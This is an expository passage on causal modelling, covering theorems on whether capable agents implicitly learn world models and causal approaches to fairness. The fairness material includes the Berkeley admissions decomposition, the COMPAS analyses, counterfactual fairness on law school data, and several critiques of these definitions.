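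Bets at even odds show only whether the agent treats an event's probability as above or below one half. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds. The point at which the agent switches again gives the probability. He confirms that causal relations between variables in the same state can remain undetermined, and proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not generally determine counterfactuals. He adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent represents distinctions its tasks never test.

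*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent meets a uniform standard. It proves that if an agent is not optimal and chooses actions by a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal, then for any permitted failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse. Small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that is 1% worse than an optimal agent at one step succeeds 37% as often when it has to get that step right 100 times.

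This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes the premise harder to satisfy as goals get longer. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For p = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 50, they bound the error at about 0.04, compared with 0.10 from the earlier formula. However, their algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment that is already known.

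### Explicit and implicit models

Pearl had argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Richens and Everitt wrote their paper partly in response to the objection that large models were adapting to many tasks although nobody had built causal models into them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a related argument in 1991, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations. The theorems support the reply that a sufficiently capable system has learned a model anyway.

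Here, "has a model" means only that an observer could compute the model from the agent's choices. An enormous lookup table with a good action for every shift or goal would qualify, although it does no reasoning. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. An advocate of explicit causal reasoning and a follower of Brooks could both accept the theorems and still disagree about how to build a robot.

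The premise of the 2024 theorem is also close to its conclusion. Richens and colleagues write, in a footnote about research on the internals of networks, that assuming good performance under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model. The proof is still informative, because it was not obvious that one agent's decisions would reveal so much. But it does not show whether any particular large model performs well enough under interventions for the theorem to apply.

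The evidence on that is mixed. A 2022 study found that a network trained on Othello moves tracks the state of the board, and that altering this internal record changes the network's predictions to match. The 20-state experiment shows that even agents with large gaps in their abilities can encode an accurate model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) argues that text is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can teach a language model how the world responds. This could plausibly explain where an implicit model comes from, but Zhu does not test it.

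The robot policy π0, however, usually failed when Xing and colleagues swapped two camera positions, despite its broad training. Moving a camera is a simple intervention, and a policy that fails after it does not have the low regret that the theorem requires.

None of this requires designers to supply a causal graph. They need training data or built-in assumptions that settle the causal questions on which the system's performance will depend, and supplying a causal model is one way to do that. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses this approach for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The designer represents possible shifts as interventions on the model, and the agent tracks how likely each state and each shift is. The paper proves that for a limited number of steps the planning problem keeps the mathematical form that standard methods rely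 on. This approach suits systems whose important variables designers can list in advance.

Richens and Everitt also hope to extract causal models from capable agents, which could help people understand systems that the agents control better than anyone can explain. The number of goals the agent must be tested on would be a serious obstacle. Nayebi notes that, for the 2025 method, this number grows with the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and depth 50, it is on the order of 100,000. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and so about a billion billion pairs of states to test for each action.

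## Berkeley graduate admissions: separating direct, indirect and spurious disparities

Reinforcement learning researchers use causal models mainly to choose actions, while fairness researchers more often use them to explain past decisions, particularly why they were worse for one group than for another.

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined all 12,763 applications. If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, with the same number of places, 277 more women would have got in. Faculty in each department make most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined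 shortfall of 26 women, while six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The shortfall disappeared because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English but only 2% in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women Berkeley would have admitted if each department had accepted them at its overall rate, and found that it had admitted 60 more. They warned that federal agencies relying on the campus-wide figures would have felt justified in withholding research money. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that there was never a lawsuit, although retellings often include one.

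*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
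| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

This is Simpson's paradox again, but with a different causal structure. In the first hospital, severity was a confounder because it influenced who got the treatment. At Berkeley, sex can influence the choice of department but not the reverse, so department is a mediator. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants, as in the adjustment formula, and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. That calculation gave the whole effect of the treatment in the hospital, but here it leaves out any effect that sex has through the choice of department.

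### Why the figures do not settle the matter

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) invent two universities where the admission rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. At the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. Everyone else applies to arts departments, which admit 10%, and the committees don't consider sex. At the second, every department admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The overall gap cannot distinguish the two universities, but admission rates by department would.

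Departmental figures can also mislead. If a department admits half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, its committee may be ignoring sex, or it may be discriminating against women. Suppose that schools discourage girls from mathematics, so that only the keenest women apply, and 75% of them are well prepared, compared with 50% of the men. If the committee admits every well-prepared man, two-thirds of the well-prepared women and nobody else, it admits half of each sex but rejects a third of the well-prepared women because they are women.

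Preparation is a hidden common cause in this example because it affects both where people apply and whether they are admitted. Bickel and colleagues had no usable data on it. They assumed that the men and women applying in each field were equally qualified, but acknowledged that this was false in general, especially for preparation in mathematics.

Even someone who knew the full causal model would have to decide whether department choice is an acceptable reason for the gap. Bickel and colleagues found that departments requiring more mathematics tended to be easier to enter. They concluded that schooling and socialisation had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. On this account, the admissions committees were mostly not responsible for the gap, but a university that decides how many places each field gets may still have been.

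### Equal selection and equal errors

The most widely used fairness criteria are statistical, so an auditor can check them without a causal graph. In what follows, A is the sensitive attribute, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction or decision.

- Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the same for every group.
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y) is the same for every group, both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0.
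- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | A, Ŷ) is the same for every group, so a given prediction comes true equally often in each.

Berkeley's campus-wide figures fail the first test. The second and third can't be applied because they require each applicant's true outcome, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done at Berkeley.

The second and third criteria came into conflict over COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with records of new arrests over the next two years, and criticised racial differences in the rate of false positives. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) recounts Northpointe's reply that these differences came entirely from different base rates of reoffending.

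Different base rates can produce different false positive rates even when labels satisfy predictive parity. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 people, 70% of those labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk reoffend in each group, so the labels satisfy predictive parity. In the first group, 60 people are labeled high-risk and 50 reoffend. In the second, 20 are labeled high-risk and 30 reoffend. Among people who do not reoffend, 18 of 50 in the first group (36%) are labeled high-risk, compared with only 6 of 70 in the second (9%).

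Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who introduced equalized odds in 2016, pointed out that neither it nor any other criterion of this type can distinguish between two causal stories that produce the same joint distribution of group, score and outcome. In the first, the score combines a person's record with something that merely reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the second, the score depends only on a real cause of the outcome, such as income.

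The two stories can match, as in this invented example of a lender. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 repay their loans. In the first story, 80% of those who repay and 20% of those who default have a good financial record, in both groups. The most accurate score is the chance of repayment given record and group, which is as follows.

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 94% | 50% |
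| Group 2 | 50% | 6% |

In the second story, people with high, middle and low incomes repay 94%, 50% and 6% of the time, whatever their group, and each person's score is the repayment rate for their income. In group 1, 68% have high incomes and 32% have middle incomes. In group 2, 32% have middle incomes and 68% have low incomes. Every combination of group, score and repayment is exactly as common as in the first story, so no test that uses only these three variables can distinguish the two lenders. But the first lender gives people with equally good records different scores because of their group, while the second gives everyone with the same income the same score.

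### Deciding which paths are fair

Causal definitions of fairness depend on how the protected attribute affects the decision. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed labeling some variables as resolving and others as proxies. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept. If department choice counts as resolving, an effect of sex on admission through that choice is not discrimination, but an effect that bypasses it is. A proxy, such as a first name, reveals the attribute and should not affect the decision. An auditor can test for proxy discrimination by changing the name on an application, which avoids the disputed question of what it would mean to change someone's sex or race.

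Other researchers label whole paths as fair or unfair. A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen arrows of the graph. In *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths and train a predictor while constraining that effect. On the COMPAS data, they allowed the path from race through prior convictions and forbade the direct path from race to the prediction. This constraint lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while training without race lowered it to 64.0%. Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019) also separates fair from unfair paths, but for decisions about individual people.

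### Splitting the Berkeley gap

In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim derived a formula that divides a gap between two groups into three parts. The direct part is the attribute's unmediated effect on the outcome, the indirect part is its effect through mediators, and the spurious part comes from confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim use the formula with a graph template they call the standard fairness model, which only requires an analyst to sort the other variables into confounders and mediators.

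For Berkeley, write m for man, w for woman, D for department and Y = 1 for admission. The key quantity is Y_{m, D(w)}, the decision if a committee took a woman for a man while her application stayed in the department that she chose as a woman. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up to the gap, the formula is

direct = P(Y_{m, D(w)} = 1 | w) − P(Y_w = 1 | w)

indirect = P(Y_m = 1 | w) − P(Y_{m, D(w)} = 1 | w)

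spurious = P(Y_m = 1 | m) − P(Y_m = 1 | w)

If no hidden factor affects both department and admission, the six-department table supplies the first term. One applies the men's admission rates to the women's choices:

(108 × 0.62 + 25 × 0.63 + 593 × 0.37 + 375 × 0.33 + 393 × 0.28 + 341 × 0.06) / 1,835 = 0.303

The women's actual rate was also 0.303, so the direct part is zero. The men's rate was 0.445, so the indirect part is 14.2 points. The spurious part is zero because this graph has no confounders of sex. On this calculation, the entire gap comes from which departments people applied to.

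Applying the women's admission rates to the men's choices of department instead gives 51.5%, so being a man now directly lowers the chance of admission by 7.0 points, and the indirect part grows to 21.2. The two answers differ mostly because of department A, which admitted women at a rate 20 points higher than men. It received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's, so this gap matters far more when the calculation uses the men's choices. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two versions, which gives a direct part of −3.5 and an indirect part of 17.7. The average is convenient, but it hides how the direct effect varies across departments.

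The parts of a disparity can also cancel out. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company hires accountants according to a test. Women do better than men of the same age, which raises their chance of a job by 14 percentage points. Older candidates also do better, and the women who apply are younger than the men because many women leave the profession early. This age difference lowers women's chance by 14 percentage points, so the company hires men and women at equal rates. Whether that is fair could depend on whether the older women left for careers they preferred or were driven out.

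### What the formula gives for COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, applied the formula to the data from Broward County. They treated age and sex as confounders, because both differ between racial groups without being effects of race. The mediators were juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The table gives each part of the gap between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-white defendants.

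| | Northpointe's predictions | Actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Sum | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The direct effect in the predictions is puzzling because Nabi and Shpitser report that Northpointe's model does not use race. If so, the 6 points presumably come from inputs that are related to race but missing from the graph. "Direct" here means only that an effect does not pass through the variables chosen for the graph. Adding another mediator could turn part of the direct effect into an indirect one, even if the program stayed the same.

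Plečko and Bareinboim also propose a rule for judging predictions. The attribute should affect the prediction only along permitted routes, and its effect along each should equal its effect on the actual outcome along the same route. The rule leads to equal selection rates if every route is forbidden and to predictive parity if every route is permitted. These two criteria are incompatible unless the outcome is unrelated to the attribute, so Plečko and Bareinboim see them as ends of a spectrum. In their tests on COMPAS, predictors that permitted more routes came closer to predictive parity and moved away from equal selection rates.

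To apply the rule, somebody must decide which routes to permit. In the worked example, an imaginary court permits only the differences due to age and sex, a choice that Plečko and Bareinboim call arbitrary. Even if the court also permitted criminal history, Northpointe's predictions might fail, because the indirect effect is 7.7 points in the predictions but 5.1 points in actual reoffending.

"Actual reoffending" in the second column means a new arrest, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. If they do, a predictor that matched the 5.1 points would reproduce that bias and still satisfy the rule wherever the court had permitted the route.

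Blocking a causal pathway can also make a model less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) estimates that, for a model predicting reoffending from the same data, removing the indirect effect narrows the gap by 5 points but lowers a standard measure of accuracy by about 12%. Removing the spurious effect narrows the gap by 3 points and lowers accuracy by 6%. The direct effect plays almost no part in these predictions.

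### The comparison with US law

Plečko and Bareinboim present their measures as a formal version of two legal doctrines. They match the direct effect to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. They match the indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, and the list of permitted routes is the causal version of that defence. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) also describes the measures as directly aligned with the two doctrines.

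Direct and indirect effects correspond only loosely to disparate treatment and disparate impact. In US law, disparate treatment usually depends on intent, which a causal graph of race and hiring decisions does not represent. An employer who rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods in order to keep out a racial group commits disparate treatment, even though the effect runs through a mediator. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this masking in the 2016 law review article that Plečko and Bareinboim cite for both doctrines. The 6-point direct effect in COMPAS, on the other hand, is weak evidence of disparate treatment if the program never received anyone's race. The decomposition also does not address whether a less harmful alternative was available, which can matter in disparate-impact cases. An employer that shows business necessity can still lose if it refused to adopt an equally effective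 practice that would have done less harm.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise it. Workers can still bring their own cases because Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment statute in 1991, and the order did not change that statute.

If courts or regulators adopted causal measures, the results would depend heavily on who draws the graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders publish a graph in advance, marked with the paths they consider acceptable. In a test on synthetic loan applicants, they built in direct discrimination that led a model to approve 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. With the correct graph, their measure of harm along forbidden paths was 0.43, far above their compliance limit of 0.05. When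 they left out the arrow from sex to the decision, the measure fell to 0.012, and the lender would have passed. Publishing the graph at least lets outsiders object to a missing arrow.

Robertson and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a model that needs no causal graph from the user. They trained it on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models, each paired with a version in which the sensitive attribute had no effect. Given a new dataset, it predicts what the outcomes would be without that effect. The assumption about causal structure then comes from the training data instead of the user. When several causal models fit the same records, as with the department whose female applicants were better prepared, the prediction depends on which of them the designers made more common in the training data.

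### Injustice that belongs to a place

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) object to starting all these paths from an individual's race or sex. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, first posted in 2025, they argue that much unfairness comes from social determinants, the conditions in which people live, and that researchers miss it by tracing effects only from individual attributes. School funding per pupil is an example, because everyone in a district shares it and political decisions shape it. Two Black women in different districts can face very different obstacles, and neighbours of different races may face the same ones.

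In their simplified model of college admissions, applicants come from either a rich region or a poor one. Minority applicants are more likely than others to come from the poor region, but within each region preparation is unrelated to race. Suppose 50% of applicants from the rich region are well prepared, compared with 20% from the poor region. Minority applicants are then less well prepared on average, and a college might respond by giving all of them a bonus. This helps minority applicants from the rich region, who are as well prepared as their neighbours, but does nothing for non-minority applicants from the poor region, who are less well prepared than applicants from the rich region.

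Tang and colleagues also see a technical obstacle in standard causal models, which assume that changing one person's attributes does not affect other people's outcomes. But a rise in one resident's income can change the neighbourhood, which then affects everyone in it, including that resident. An ordinary causal graph of one individual cannot represent such loops.

The first part of the objection is easier to answer than the second. An analyst can add school funding to a graph, and Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder. The influence of funding would then appear in the spurious part of the gap, which an auditor might permit without asking who decided how to fund the schools. The Berkeley records began when people applied, so they left out the earlier schooling that Bickel and colleagues blamed for the gap. The 14.2 points therefore measure how much department choice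 mattered, but not why men and women chose differently.

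## Law school admissions and counterfactual fairness

The Berkeley formulas divide up a gap between two groups. A rejected applicant may want to know something narrower, namely whether she would have got in if she had been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a definition. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person's sensitive attribute been different. Write A for the attribute, X for the rest of the person's record, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

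P(Ŷ_{A=a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A=a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person. The left side keeps her attribute as it is, while the right side changes it and everything it affects. AI safety researchers later connected this condition to the incentives of trained agents.

Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker, second-level requirement, that changing everyone's attribute would not change the average prediction. They rejected it because a predictor could meet it while strongly favouring half the population and strongly disfavouring the other half because of their race. The simplest way to satisfy the stricter definition is to predict only from variables that the attribute does not affect.

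### Predicting first-year grades

Kusner and colleagues use a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools as their test case. It records each student's race, sex, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and average grade in the first year. A school would like to predict applicants' first-year grades. Kusner and colleagues assume that race and sex affect all three academic measures, so a fair predictor could not use any of the recorded variables directly. They therefore infer an unrecorded variable, in two ways.

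The first model assumes that each student has some amount of knowledge, K, which is independent of race and sex. Knowledge, race and sex together produce the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade, each with some random noise. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. Use each student's record to infer a probability distribution for that student's K.
3. Train a predictor of first-year grades that uses only K.

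The second model does without K. It treats a student's GPA as the sum of a constant, a contribution from race, a contribution from sex and a personal remainder:

GPA = b + w_R · race + w_S · sex + ε

A regression estimates the first three terms, and subtracting them from the actual GPA leaves ε. The same steps give a remainder for the LSAT score, and the predictor uses only the two remainders. This model requires stronger assumptions, because it specifies exactly what GPA and LSAT score each student would have had as a member of another group.

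| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5 to 6% larger than those of the predictor that uses all the features. Kusner and colleagues also simulated how the two unfair predictors' predictions would change if students' race or sex had been different. The predictions shifted with race but hardly at all with sex, which had little effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. The simulation assumed the knowledge model was true, so it did not test that model.

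### Changing the record or changing the person

A common shortcut for testing counterfactual fairness is to change the race field in someone's record, leave everything else as it is, and see whether the prediction changes. This can give the opposite verdict to the full counterfactual test, which also changes whatever race affects. Suppose better schools add 5 points to the exam score of everyone in group 1. An applicant from group 0 who scores 150 would then have scored 155 in group 1. If a college rates applicants by their score alone, changing only the race field leaves her rating at 150, so the college passes the shortcut test even though her rating would have been 155 in group 1. If another college subtracts 5 points from the scores of group 1, changing only the race field lowers her rating to 145, so the college fails the shortcut test even though her rating would have been 150 in either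 group.

| | Her actual record (group 0, 150) | Only the group edited (group 1, 150) | Had she been in group 1 (group 1, 155) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 150 | 150 | 155 |
| Score minus 5 for group 1 | 150 | 145 | 150 |

The first college passes the editing test but is counterfactually unfair, because she would have received a higher rating if she had belonged to the other group. The second college is counterfactually fair even though it fails the editing test.

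Leaving race out of the data can create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues prove this with an example of car insurance in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A linear regression of accidents on car colour alone overcharges members of that race. Adding race to the regression corrects for the preference and makes it counterfactually fair, but only because race has no effect on accidents in this example. If a protected attribute also affects the outcome, a regression on all the variables carries that effect into its predictions, which is why the law school method trains on the inferred factors alone.

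*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) makes the same point about loans. A woman's income might have been different had she been a man, so an auditor cannot simply change the gender on her record. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) nevertheless uses the edited record as a practical approximation. Its method averages a model's predictions for the two versions of each record. On three standard datasets, it narrowed gaps in selection rates by up to 38% and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The method removes the direct use of the attribute, but it can also undo a deliberate correction. Applied to the second college, it would subtract 2.5 points from everybody, and our applicant's rating would again be 5 points higher had she been in group 1.

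### When the records fit several models

The 155 came from an assumed model. Real records are seldom enough to determine a person's counterfactual score, and even experiments may not be enough, as with the severe patient in the first hospital. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and call such models conjectures open to revision. In a companion paper, they propose training a predictor to be approximately fair under several competing models at once.

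*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) reports the uncertainty instead. Its method uses the fact that when all recorded variables have finitely many values, the hidden factors can be treated as having finitely many values too, without loss of generality. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. The algorithm repeatedly samples functions and hidden-factor distributions that fit the data, computes the fairness measure for each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

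They applied it to the COMPAS risk scores from Broward County. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For a woman charged with a felony who also had at most two priors, the range is −6 to 31 percentage points, so being a man could have either raised or lowered the chance.

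These ranges still depend on the causal graph. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm that infers graphs from data, along with some background assumptions, and obtained a graph with no causal path from race to the score. Under that graph, COMPAS is necessarily counterfactually fair with respect to race, and the whole 25-point gap in high scores between African-American and other defendants counts as spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim used a different graph for data from the same county and found both direct and indirect effects of race. The two analyses define the groups and the outcome somewhat differently, but the choice of graph alone can change the verdict from unfair to fair. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect of this size should still count as unfair.

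Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, also vary the causal graph. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to check. The method resamples the data many times, infers graphs from each sample within constraints set by the auditor, and records how often a classifier's decisions switch under each graph. In a test on synthetic data, adding the constraint that the sensitive attribute comes before the other variables cut the average variance of a logistic regression's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

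But when Valério and colleagues instead ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of the two features, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, and fewer decisions switched. An auditor who wrongly ruled out that arrow would get a reassuring answer with a very narrow margin of error.

Another problem is that the law school data cover only people who got into law school. If schools admit students based on exam scores and poor schooling lowers one group's scores, applicants from that group need more knowledge to get in. Knowledge and race would then be correlated among enrolled students even if they were independent among all applicants, so the first model would be wrong about the people it was fitted to.

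### Is it just equal selection rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness basically amounts to demographic parity, the simple statistical test from the previous section. Counterfactually fair predictors typically use only background factors. If those factors are independent of race, the predictions are too, so they satisfy demographic parity.

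This half of the argument holds when nothing confounds the attribute, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of Berkeley admissions without confounding. Under counterfactual fairness, Berkeley's campus-wide gap was unfair even if every committee ignored sex. Kusner and colleagues avoid this conclusion with a path-specific version of the definition, which allows sex to affect admission through the applicant's choice of department.

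With confounding, counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity. If one racial group is older on average but race does not affect age, a predictor based only on age is counterfactually fair with respect to race but still gives the two groups different predictions on average.

The disputed half of the argument is Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that anyone can turn a predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. In their proof, they define the person's background factor as the prediction itself. The prediction qualifies as a background factor because it is independent of race, and a predictor that outputs this factor is counterfactually fair by definition.

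Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that naming a number after a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. The XOR pair from the first section illustrates the objection. Suppose half of each group passes an exam and a college admits everyone who passes, which satisfies demographic parity. In one world, group membership has no effect on the exam. In the other, every applicant would have had the opposite result as a member of the other group. The admissions rule is counterfactually fair to every applicant in the first world and unfair to every applicant in the second, yet no survey or experiment could distinguish the two worlds.

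Silva's own example uses exam scores that follow a bell curve in each group. A college measures how many standard deviations each applicant's score is above or below their group's average and uses that as its prediction. This satisfies parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between an applicant's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 1, everyone keeps the same relative position and the prediction is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, applicants one standard deviation above their group's average would, on average, be only half a standard deviation above the other group's average. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so the correlation cannot be estimated from the data.

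Parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only if we assume something like a correlation of 1. Rosenblatt and Witter knew that parity is not enough once someone has fixed the causal model. They consider an analyst who has only a predictor and may choose the model. Their theorem holds in that setting, but it mainly shows that counterfactual fairness is an empty requirement if the person being audited can pick the model afterwards.

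They also reran the law school experiment and added a simple baseline, which finds a student's rank within their own group and predicts the grade at that rank in the whole population.

| Predictor | Error in the rerun | Probability of group differences this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred knowledge | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rank within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

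The predictor based on remainders was the most accurate of the three but clearly violated parity, which counts against the causal model behind it. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that if a model's background factors can be computed exactly from the record, as they can in this one, the model's assumptions imply parity, and data can refute them. In the rerun, the LSAT remainders were not independent of race and sex, so part of the law school model appears to be false.

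In the rerun, the knowledge and rank predictors also put a sample of 40 Black men in very different orders, even though both satisfied parity. The criterion therefore does little to determine who should get a place. Rosenblatt and Witter would require a fair method to keep people within each group in the same order as an ordinary prediction does. That rule is easy to explain to applicants, but it assumes that the original order was fair.

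### Policies that nobody would choose

Another objection concerns the results of using such definitions to make decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that has a limited number of places and sees each applicant's race and test score. Its stakeholders care about diversity and how many students graduate. They may weigh these differently, but none objects to more of either.

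According to the theorem, a policy constrained by any of the common causal definitions is almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is an unconstrained policy that every such stakeholder would prefer. "Almost always" means that the exceptions make up a negligible part of the space of possible distributions, a technical sense close to the one in the causal hierarchy theorem.

A lottery can be such a policy. Suppose a group has 200 applicants and 100 places. Half of the applicants have an 80% chance of graduating and half have a 40% chance. A lottery produces 60 graduates on average, while admitting the stronger half produces 80 and leaves diversity unchanged, so every stakeholder who values graduates would prefer to admit the stronger half. Any policy that admits a weaker applicant over a stronger one from the same group can be improved in the same way, and causal constraints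 usually force some choices of that kind.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that counterfactual fairness can force the college to admit everybody with the same probability when it is uncertain what score a person would have had in the other group. An applicant's chance of admission must then equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in that group. Suppose the applicants with the best chance have an 80% chance, and they might have had any score in the other group. Since no score gets more than 80%, the average can be 80% only if every score in that group gets 80%. The same reasoning in the other direction gives everyone in the first group 80% too.

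This result does not apply to the law school predictor based on remainders, because that predictor assigns each student exactly one counterfactual score. In the 5-point example, the college can favour students with 150 in group 0 and 155 in group 1 over those with 140 and 145. The result is a bigger problem for the knowledge predictor. K itself would not change with race, but the school sees only an estimate of K based on exam results, and that estimate would have been different with different luck in the exams.

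Silva replies that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and that a college can add other aims, including diversity, when it turns predictions into decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues study decisions, so their theorem does not rule out using counterfactually fair predictions in this way. But it is a reason against imposing the criterion directly on admissions decisions.

People also disagree about what to value. The theorem assumes that stakeholders judge a policy only by its results, which excludes anyone who would accept slightly fewer graduates in exchange for a fair procedure. Silva argues that graduation rates and loan defaults partly reflect prejudice, so a college or bank that optimises for these outcomes repeats it. He concedes that a student or business owner may still face that prejudice after being admitted or funded, and may end up worse off. He would have institutions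 share the burden of failure, for example through government funds for risky loans or easier transfers between degree programmes. Those remedies might well help, but a fairness constraint on the predictor does not provide them.

### Can race or sex change on its own?

The analysis so far assumes that it makes sense to ask what someone's exam score would have been if they had been of another race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that causal graphs can represent categories such as race and sex. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others.

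In the Berkeley graph, one arrow runs from sex to department and another from sex to admission. Modularity implies that someone could cut the first arrow without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Being steered towards some subjects and away from others is part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, much as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor and not a result of it. On their view, these social meanings distinguish sex discrimination from an irrational dislike of people with size 8 feet. They want diagrams that show what makes up a social category, to inform debate about which uses of that category are wrong.

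Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) use law school admissions as their example in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They warn that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories, since it involves hypothetically changing a person's social category, and some categories may not allow this.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each possible by itself even if nobody could make them all together. They also cite experiments that vary the names on job applications to change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Silva is blunter, and calls it a "zombie" argument to say that because race is complex, no aspect of it can be a cause.

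These replies work best where a decision-maker reacts to perceived race. They help less in the law school case, because changing the name on an application would not change the LSAT score. The model requires the score the applicant would have earned after a different childhood, which depends on which parts of that childhood one imagines changing. A modeller could specify those parts, for example by asking about better-funded schools, but the clearer claim would then be about school funding rather than race as a whole. Listing possible changes also does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to how the category is understood, not to whether anyone could carry out the experiment.

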